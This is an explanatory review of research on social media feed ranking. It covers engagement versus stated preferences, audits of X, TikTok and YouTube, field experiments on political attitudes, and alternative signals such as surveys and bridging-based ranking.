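As the platform makes its content more moreish, the length of a visit triples while its value to the user falls from 4 to 0. If the content becomes any more moreish, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the level that maximises time spent always leaves the user with zero net value. They suggest this could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

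Visits average five items in both the third and last rows, but the user gets seven times as much value in the last. The platform couldn't tell these feeds apart even if it recorded the length of every visit, because swapping p and q doesn't change the distribution of visit lengths. An A/B test that measured only session length would therefore rate them equally.

A platform that maximises time spent does nearly as well as it can for its users if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Time can also mislead when people aren't acting on impulse, for example if they have to sit through a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out which situation a platform is in. If people's ratings of their visits start to fall as the visits get longer, impulse is probably keeping them there.

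Nobody's tastes change in this model, so the harm it describes doesn't require the shaping that Russell worries about, or even a profit motive. But the model assumes that people's reflective judgement is always right. A man who watches silly videos after a long shift may understand what he needs better than he did when he planned to watch lectures.

### What people enjoy and what they approve of

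Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested the gap in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and trained models to predict both answers. Then 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles and were recommended one of the remaining ten. This was either the article the models predicted they would most actually want, the one they would most ideally want, or one chosen at random.

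The table compares the first two groups, using the 2,504 participants for whom the two models would have picked different articles. All ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
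| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

All participants had to read the recommended article, even if they had not chosen it, so the ratings include those from people who would normally have skipped it. The "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" model was more likely to recommend the paternity scandal.

In this experiment, clicks were a fair guide to what people enjoyed but a poor guide to whether they felt better off. The experiment is weaker evidence that companies would benefit from following people's ideals, because each person read one article, the difference in willingness to return was small, and people who say they would use a service again may not do so.

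### Twitter's ranking compared with users' own ratings

The most direct test on a real feed is an audit, a study in which outsiders measure what a ranking system shows. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, as a chronological feed.

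They mixed the two sets and asked participants which emotions each tweet's author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. For political tweets, they also asked whether the tweet was hostile to the other side and whether it changed how participants felt about that side.

Earlier studies found that emotional posts get more engagement, but people may choose to follow emotional accounts. The chronological feed already reflects those choices, so if the ranked feed contains more anger than the chronological one, Twitter's algorithm is amplifying anger.

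The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

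The ranked feed also contained more hostility towards the reader's own political side or the opposing one (+0.24), and its political tweets made people feel worse about their opponents (−0.17). But readers also reported feeling slightly happier (+0.12).

Overall, people wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones. They wanted the ranked political tweets less, so the overall preference probably came from tweets about other things. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so engagement weakly matched people's stated preferences for the feed as a whole, but not for political tweets.

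Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed contained less anger, sadness and hostility, and more happiness, than Twitter's ranking. This suggests that the algorithm showed people more angry tweets than they would have picked for themselves.

The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. They also rated twenty tweets in a row, whereas users normally scroll past most tweets. However, the results were broadly the same when the language model GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the tweets' emotions and hostility. The audit measured immediate reactions, so it can't show whether ranking has a lasting effect on political attitudes.

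### Values on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared feeds with people's basic values rather than their opinions of single posts. They used a standard list of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. In September and October 2024, 715 American X users filled in a questionnaire about their values and installed an extension that collected their "For You" and "Following" feeds.

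The researchers used a language model to label the values each post expressed. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) argues that these values are defined precisely enough for such models to label posts as accurately as experts. The researchers then estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed, using only posts from accounts the user followed.

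X amplified posts that expressed tradition, security and obedience to rules, and showed fewer posts about caring and concern for others. To see whether this suited each user, Epstein and colleagues calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
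|---|---|---|
| Values in posts by followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values that X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that shared their values, but X then tended to pick posts that didn't. Across all users, the correlation between their values and those X amplified was −0.15, weak but clearly below zero. In a second study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The difference between the parties appeared in both studies, but it is uncertain whether X's choices conflicted with Republicans' values.

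Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible, since Twitter's 2023 code weighted them far more heavily than likes. In the loop they propose, users who reply to posts that offend them are shown more such posts, as Bier, X's former head of product, described for ragebait. Democrats would be affected more often because they reply more to posts that offend them.

This explanation rests on little data. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only 6.8 per cent of these, or about 65, were replies. The explanation also doesn't account for the slightly negative figure for Republicans in the first study, since their replies fitted their values. And the analysis seems to use one list of amplified values for everyone. If X promotes posts about tradition to all its users, the result will suit Republicans better even if Democrats never reply to posts.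 Epstein and colleagues say the proposed mechanism still needs a causal test.

Some reports claimed more than the paper found. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper found the opposite for likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports that X serves Democrats more ragebait, but the paper measured the values in posts, not ragebait. The paper also describes X's ranking in 2024, before the company replaced most of the system and raised the weight of replies to friends.

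### Do "not interested" buttons work?

If behaviour is a poor guide to what people want, a platform can give them controls to state their preferences. According to Stray, most of these controls are used by only 1 or 2 per cent of users. More people use a control that is visible on every post, such as the small X that removes a post on Facebook and Instagram.

On TikTok, "Not Interested" is in the share menu or appears after a long press on a video. Kaplan and colleagues tested it with automated accounts. They trained one account to like cooking videos, copied its viewing history to new accounts and had these react in different ways to the next 200 videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them and 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them. For accounts that pressed "Not Interested", the share was 4.75 per cent, about the same as in a feed with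 no personalisation.

The last group watched each cooking video before pressing the button. This sent TikTok contradictory signals, and it gave more weight to the explicit one. The button's effect was less consistent in a larger set of tests, which also covered fitness and sports betting. It worked better than skipping in ten of fifteen runs and made no clear difference in the other five.

An unwanted topic could come back once accounts stopped pressing the button, but these accounts had also started watching videos on the topic again. The topic came back in eleven of fifteen runs after a period of skipping, and less often after a period of using the button.

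Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News (*Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?*, 2026) that a button that doesn't work as promised is a dark pattern, a design that misleads users, and breaks European law. TikTok could answer that someone who watches cooking videos again has become interested again. That is reasonable for cooking, but a man trying to give up gambling may watch a betting video in a weak moment and would need the platform to keep applying his earlier request.

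Two audits of YouTube's version of the button got very different results. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had automated accounts watch 40 videos on a political or anti-religious topic, then tried to remove that topic from the accounts' recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88 per cent of recommendations on that topic from the home page on average. None of the methods they tried had much effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

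Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* used data from 22,722 volunteers. In that study, YouTube's "Not interested" button prevented only 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations and the dislike button 12 per cent, according to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*.

User behaviour probably explains much of the difference. The automated accounts repeatedly pressed the button on videos about one well-defined topic and watched nothing else. Mozilla's volunteers could reject any video they chose, and Liu and colleagues point out that they may have kept watching similar ones. The 88 per cent therefore shows what the button can do for a very persistent user, while the 11 per cent is closer to what ordinary users get. Of the 300 American YouTube users Liu and colleagues surveyed, 44 per cent didn't know the button existed.

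Platforms also change their systems often. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that results from earlier audits were hard to reproduce and stayed valid only briefly. The YouTube tests used the site as it was in 2022.

### The case for engagement

Stray defends engagement as a signal, though he wants platforms to use others too. He argues that people who return to a product for months or years must be getting something out of it, and that "we genuinely do spend more of our time on things that matter to us". The studies partly support this. Twitter's users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, X's users mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, and readers enjoyed the articles they were more likely to click on. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, even the "actual" recommendations left people feeling better off than random ones did.

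But people also return out of habit, as we saw with Meta's defence of time spent. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user comes back whether a visit is worth 7 to her or 1, and leaves only when its value drops below zero, so her return doesn't show how much she values the visit. She also has more foresight than many people do. Someone who underestimates how long she will scroll could keep coming back to a feed that makes her worse off.

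A practical argument for optimising engagement is that platforms have few survey answers and must predict the rest, as YouTube does with its star ratings. Stray points out that this uses the same technology as predicting clicks. Stated preferences are harder to use when answers are scarce, but that doesn't make clicks a better measure of what people say they want.

Survey answers can also be biased, because people may say what they think is respectable or what the researcher wants to hear. Economists often trust choices more for this reason. None of these studies measures how much of the gap comes from this bias. People can also misjudge their own feeds. In the X study, both Democrats and Republicans thought the algorithm slightly favoured their values, when on average it disfavoured them.

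The worry that stated preferences lead to echo chambers has better support. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, the feed became less hostile almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed also showed fewer tweets by political opponents, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from their feelings under Twitter's ranking. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds which only reflect people's values would be "a very scary and dark reality", though he guessed that many people do want to see a range of views.

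This may be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference reduced this. Each person's Twitter feed was also built from only about twenty tweets, half of them chosen for engagement, so the pool may have contained few polite tweets from opponents. When Milli and colleagues favoured the less hostile of any two tweets a reader wanted equally, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side, so a feed can take account of what people say they want without becoming an echo chamber.

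## Do ranked feeds change what people believe and do?

The audit by Milli and colleagues recorded how people felt about a tweet just after reading it. To find out whether a feed has a lasting effect, researchers have to give similar people different feeds for days or months and then compare the groups. Several teams have done this and found that ranking makes people use a platform more. The effects on political attitudes are small, and in one experiment attitudes changed when researchers switched the ranking on but not when they switched it off.

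### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes an experiment that Guess, Malhotra and colleagues ran with Meta during the 2020 American election. From 24 September to 23 December, they gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed, while a control group kept the ranked one.

The people with chronological feeds spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and were less active on them. On both platforms they saw more political posts and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less content with uncivil language, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

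After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people were on policy issues, or in affective polarisation, meaning how much more people dislike the other party than their own.

This doesn't prove that the individual changes to the feed had no effect. Less incivility and more untrustworthy content could have pushed attitudes in opposite directions. People with the chronological feed also spent less time on the platforms, so the experiment changed how much they used social media as well as what they saw there.

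### Did Meta's emergency measures affect the result?

During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. It hasn't published the dates of most of them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that these changes altered the control group's feed and that the original paper didn't report them. Using other data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views dropped by about 24 per cent after election day and stayed lower until March.

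The objection matters most for the idea that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation. In the experiment, untrustworthy content made up a 41 per cent smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. If the emergency measures lowered the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent throughout, then under the normal algorithm it would still have been 22 per cent smaller than the chronological feed's (0.59 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78), which is about half the measured difference.

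That calculation is rough. The drop began almost six weeks into the experiment, so 24 per cent is too high for the whole period. But a surge of false stories after the election may have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, while the experimenters counted all posts by users with at least two reports against them.

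The emergency measures also limit what the experiment can show about attitudes, because for much of its run it compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranked one. *Science*, which published the paper, acknowledged in an editorial that the measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* argues that such research is hard to replicate when academics depend on a platform's own classifiers and categories.

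### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, were able to run their experiment without X's help because X lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the ranked feed before the experiment, and the rest had been using the chronological one.

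This gave the researchers two experiments. They could measure the effect of turning ranking on for people who had been using the chronological feed, and the effect of turning it off, as the 2020 study did, for people who had been using the ranked feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For political attitudes, a positive number means a move in a conservative direction.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
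|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | **+0.14** | −0.06 |
| All attitudes to policies and current news | **+0.12** | +0.02 |
| Policy priorities | **+0.11** | +0.04 |
| Opposition to investigating Donald Trump | **+0.08** | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | **+0.12** | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the figures in bold are statistically significant. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25 per cent of people who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

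The right-hand column includes 3,759 people, about three times as many as the left-hand column, so a small sample doesn't explain its lack of effects. Its estimate for all attitudes is also precise enough to rule out an opposite effect about as large as the one in the left-hand column.

The shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. However, Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to test this reliably. They also relied mainly on participants' own reports of whether they had kept to their assigned feed, and 85 per cent said they mostly or always had.

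### Why switching it off didn't reverse the effect

X's ranked feed showed people more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed did. Some users began to follow these activists. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account by the end of the study, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who didn't switch.

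Someone who discovers an activist through the ranked feed and follows him will still see his posts after returning to the chronological feed, because that feed shows posts from accounts she follows. Gauthier and colleagues examined people's chronological feeds after seven weeks. People put on the ranked feed by the experiment had 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who weren't. Those who switched ranking off kept following much the same mix of accounts, including many that the algorithm may have led them to years earlier.

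This explanation is plausible but not fully proven. Nobody in the experiment switched ranking on and then off again, so Gauthier and colleagues inferred that the effect lasts by comparing two different groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were older and better educated on average and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but they couldn't rule out the influence of unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

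They also couldn't measure how much of the shift in attitudes came from the newly followed accounts. The ranked feed itself may have changed people's minds, and people can keep an opinion after they stop seeing the posts that led to it. Either way, switching the ranking off wouldn't immediately undo the change.

Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether fit the explanation, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. When researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook in 2018, their political polarisation fell. A similar experiment in 2020 lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, but that result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

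### A different reading of the 2020 result

By 2020 Facebook had been ranking its feed for about a decade. If ranking had already influenced whom people followed and what they thought, three months without it would not necessarily have changed either. The experiment by Guess and colleagues therefore measured the effects of removing ranking for people who were used to it, not the effects of introducing it.

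We can't conclude that Facebook's ranking had the same effects as X's. Many connections on Facebook are friends and relatives whom people know from elsewhere, so the algorithm may have less influence over those connections. The two experiments also conflict less than their headlines suggest. Neither found any effect on affective polarisation. X's ranking changed opinions about a particular war and certain court cases, but those opinions are probably less settled than feelings about political parties.

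Platforms also change faster than researchers can publish. The political scientist Kevin Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021, under pressure from TikTok. In his view, the 2020 experiment was "already historical" when its results came out in 2023. The same caution applies to the X experiment, because the company has since replaced most of its ranking system.

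### Reordering hostile posts

Ranked and chronological feeds differ in many ways at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed users' exposure to only one kind of content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; a later version appeared in *Science* in 2025). They built a browser extension that intercepted a user's "For You" feed on X, sent it to a language model and reordered it. This added about three seconds when the feed first loaded.

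The model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. The extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds.

The researchers recruited 1,256 American users in the summer of 2024. After three days of ordinary use, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of one group for a week and inserted extra ones into the feeds of another. Each had its own control group. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100.

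| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, while using the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while using the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But the estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the estimates. This imprecision may be why a 23 per cent increase in exposure seems to have had as much effect as a 91 per cent cut. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Nobody measured whether the change in warmth lasted.

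In a summary for the organisation that publishes *Science*, Walter Beckwith writes that "even small changes in exposure" can affect how people feel about the other party. The word "small" fits the group shown extra hostile posts better than the group that had nine in ten hostile posts removed.

The experiment shows that hostile content affects feelings, but it does not show that X's ranking makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would. Gauthier and colleagues compared the two feeds and found no effect on affective polarisation. The two results are compatible because a chronological feed also contains hostile posts from the accounts a person follows, whereas the extension removed nearly all such posts from the top of the feed.

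### Are longer experiments more revealing?

A larger experiment suggests that changing feeds for longer doesn't necessarily have larger effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of thousands of people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. They tested five alternative rankings, most designed to reduce polarisation. Affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on average across the five. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100.

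The researchers detected no effect on support for political violence, empathy with opponents or knowledge of the news. Their extension worked only on computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, so the same rankings might have a larger effect if a platform adopted them.

In a published review of a proposal for a later experiment on the network Bluesky, one referee warned that field studies of polarisation usually find effects well below 0.1 standard deviations. The referee cited a 2021 study of 17,635 people that found effects of 0.03 to 0.06 and still counted as one of the stronger results. An experiment with a few hundred people per group would probably miss an effect that small, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that there was no effect.

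The Bluesky experiment also looked at people's beliefs about what is normal. For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks. One was ranked by engagement, as on the major platforms, and another was chronological. According to Northwestern University (2026), where Brady works, the engagement ranking amplified moralised, emotional and toxic political posts. The researchers argue that seeing more of these posts distorts people's idea of how others talk about politics.

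A feed could plausibly influence people this way without persuading them of anything. Users may keep their own views but come to believe that everyone is furious and that insults are acceptable. A referee of Brady and colleagues' proposal pointed out that a changed impression isn't necessarily mistaken. If a hostile feed also makes users more tolerant of hostility, they may be right to think that others accept it. To show that people misjudge the norm, researchers need to measure what others find acceptable and whether the feed has changed that too.

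### YouTube: recommendations and people's own choices

Some people worry that YouTube's recommendations create a filter bubble by showing viewers only one side, or lead them step by step towards extreme videos. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, building a site that looked like YouTube and used real videos. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they varied whether the recommendations were balanced or slanted, then measured opinions on the policies in the videos. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on these opinions.

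These experiments were short, and the participants knew they were using a research site. Stray and colleagues doubt that results from simulated platforms apply to ordinary use. People also can't build up subscriptions, the equivalent of followed accounts on X, in a single session.

Another problem is that recommendations and choices influence each other. If someone watches many partisan videos, YouTube may have led him to them, or it may be recommending them because he looks for them. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) separated the two by having automated accounts copy real people's viewing histories. Some accounts then continued with the videos the person had gone on to watch, while others followed YouTube's recommendations.

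On average, the accounts that followed recommendations ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the people had chosen. The difference was largest for people who had watched the most partisan material. When accounts switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside the video stopped reflecting earlier partisan viewing after about 30 videos, but the home page took longer to adjust.

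Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation* cites such work to argue that extreme viewing is mainly due to user demand. It also mentions a study in which only 0.4 per cent of YouTube's recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. That rate covers all recommendations and may be much higher for a small group of users. YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, so studies of later behaviour can't show what the system did before then.

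Automated accounts can measure what YouTube recommends but not whether it persuades anyone. They also can't show whether a person was already interested in a subject before using YouTube or whether a recommendation years earlier introduced them to it.

There is even less sign of an effect on people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) used two large panel studies, covering the 2020 election and the Covid-19 pandemic, along with records of people's online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in that ability. The studies were observational and concern social media use in general rather than ranking, but they fit the null results on political knowledge in 2020 and on knowledge of the news in 2024.

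### What likes and shares teach people who post

So far, these experiments have measured effects on readers. Ranking may have a larger effect on those who write the posts, because it partly determines how many people respond to their posts.

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied this response in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They trained software to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When people received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage, they tended to express more of it later. This pattern could have other causes, such as a scandal that makes both a user and her followers angry for several days. So the researchers also ran two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter, where they controlled the number of likes. Participants learned to post outrage more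 often when outrage earned more likes.

People learn this from other users' reactions, so they could learn it on a chronological feed too. Ranking strengthens the effect if the algorithm shows outraged posts to more people, who then add more likes. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes a feedback loop in which people seeking attention and status repeat whatever the algorithm rewards, and says engineers have little control over where the loop leads. BuzzFeed and several European political parties described a similar pressure after Facebook changed its ranking weights in 2018.

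Munger thinks this feedback from audiences to producers is "by far the largest effect" of social media. Clementson (2026) makes a related argument about misinformation in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone. Clementson calls ranking a selection environment and argues that it can damage public information even if it rarely changes a reader's mind.

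Ordinary feed experiments would miss this. Suppose people in a town write 100 posts a week about local politics, and 20 of them are personal attacks. The ranked feed gives each attack three times as many views as any other post. The writers notice and start writing 40 attacks a week.

| | Attacks in a chronological feed | Attacks in the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the writers adapt | 20% | 43% |
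| After the writers adapt | 40% | 67% |

If researchers then move some readers to a chronological feed, the share of attacks those readers see will fall from 67 to 40 per cent, and the researchers will conclude that ranking adds 27 percentage points. The full effect is 47 points, because the share would have been 20 per cent if the feed had never been ranked. The comparison misses the other 20 points because the writers' new habits affect both groups of readers.

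Milli and colleagues note that the experiment by Guess and colleagues could not measure how ranking affects what people write, and Stray and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own experiment. A few thousand readers with altered feeds are too few to give a politician or a journalist any reason to write differently. To measure this effect, a platform could change the ranking for a whole country, or randomly vary how much reach it gives different writers for the same kind of post, and then track what they write.

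We can only guess how far ranking has changed what people post across a whole platform until someone measures it on a real one. Munger's claim comes from a theoretical model, Clementson's article is a commentary, and political parties have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own attacks. The experiments by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues do support the first step of the argument, that people post more of what earns likes.

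### Why an effect doesn't prove an aim

The best-established effect of ranking is that people use a platform more. We know from companies' launch metrics and internal targets that they seek this effect. We couldn't learn that from the experimental results alone, because people might use X more whether its engineers were trying to increase use or to show them better posts.

The political shift on X is harder to interpret, because it is unclear whether anyone designed the feed to make people more conservative. Elon Musk owned the company at the time and endorsed Trump a year later, and Gauthier and colleagues say that a feed's effects depend partly on its owner's preferences. But they also cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content years before Musk bought the company.

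Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, offers another explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He thinks that the algorithm promoted the most engaging political content, which happened to be conservative in that setting, and that attitudes changed as a by-product. In another country, the same objective might move people to the left. This fits what we know about the ranking formula, but the experiment can't confirm it, because a feed designed to promote conservative views could produce the same results.

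Evidence of a political aim would have to come from inside the company. It might be a ranking weight that depends on a post's politics, or a record of staff keeping a change because a test showed it moved users' opinions. No such evidence has become public.

X's published formula raises the scores of posts whose authors a user is likely to follow, and following accounts seems to make the political effect persist. But the weight is the same whether the author is a conservative activist, a liberal activist or someone who doesn't post about politics.

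## What happens when a feed is ranked for something other than engagement?

Most large platforms already rank by more than engagement, and some have tested what happens when they remove the other signals. Cunningham and colleagues collected such results at a workshop where 18 people from platforms and research institutions discussed 20 propositions about ranking. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement brings more people back than a chronological feed does. They also concluded that other signals, mainly quality ratings and survey answers, can raise retention further. Some of their evidence is public, including leaked Facebook documents, but some comes only from participants' statements about their own companies.

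With these signals added, the scoring formula becomes:

score = Σ weight(action) × P(action) + a × quality + b × predicted survey answer

The numbers a and b are further weights that the company chooses.

### Quality ratings

A quality rating is a score for an item that doesn't depend on who is looking at it. Paid raters assign some of these scores, and classifiers trained on raters' judgements assign others. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice".

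Facebook tested its ratings by removing many of them from the ranking for a random group of users. The most important were those against clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month, the users without these ratings were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users.

YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos lowered watch time by 0.5 per cent in the first three weeks but had raised it by the third month. A team that looked only at activity in an ordinary pre-launch test could have rejected both measures.

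Ranking for quality reduces engagement in the short term because low-quality posts often get more of it. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they later say they didn't like them. You can't measure this conflict between quality and engagement by comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one, because the ranked feed's quality terms have already removed some of the worst posts. In the 2020 election experiment, the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content, but that doesn't mean ranking by predicted engagement alone would have favoured reliable sources.

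### Asking people about posts

Platforms survey a small random sample of users about single posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" Because the sample is random, the answers don't come mainly from the few people who press buttons most often. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were using such surveys. Like YouTube with its star ratings, they train models to predict the answers they didn't collect.

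The predictions can be weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so its model explained about 4 per cent of the variation. Rough predictions can still be useful across millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

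Several platforms said at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but others did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this, so the case that surveys help retention is weaker than the case for quality ratings.

The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Workshop participants had got quite different responses to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" On five-point scales, people rarely chose anything below four. YouTube tried to correct for this with a scale on which four of the five options were positive, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

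### Bridging: approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking favours items that people on both sides of a divide approve of. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) gives a simple illustration in which the post that both political parties like comes first and the most divisive post comes last.

The best-known example is Community Notes on X, which started as Birdwatch when X was still Twitter. Users write notes that correct a post or add context, and other users rate the notes. Software then decides which notes to display, but it doesn't rank the posts themselves.

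The ratings form a huge table, with a row for each rater and a column for each note, and most of its cells are empty. The software looks for a few numbers per rater and per note that reproduce the known ratings as closely as possible, a technique called matrix factorisation. In simplified form:

predicted rating = h + v × s

Here h is the note's general helpfulness, v is the rater's viewpoint and s is the note's slant. The software infers each rater's viewpoint from the pattern of agreement and disagreement, without labels for who is on the left or the right. The full version also accounts for raters who are generous to every note.

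Suppose 80 left-leaning people (v = −1) and 20 right-leaning people (v = +1) rate two notes as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0).

| Note | Helpful to left-leaning raters | Helpful to right-leaning raters | Total helpful ratings | h | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5% | 77 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65 | 0.65 | 0 |

Note A would win a simple vote. But the software attributes much of Note A's support to the raters' viewpoint, so Note B gets the higher score for general helpfulness and is more likely to appear.

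Twitter's researchers reported in 2022 that notes chosen this way were rated more helpful and were better at correcting false information. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality.

Other researchers look for bridging qualities in the text itself. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) used classifiers to rank constructive and curious comments higher, and found that readers saw the discussion as more respectful, trustworthy and interesting. This method can rank a comment before anyone has reacted to it, but it relies on the classifier recognising the right qualities.

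### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

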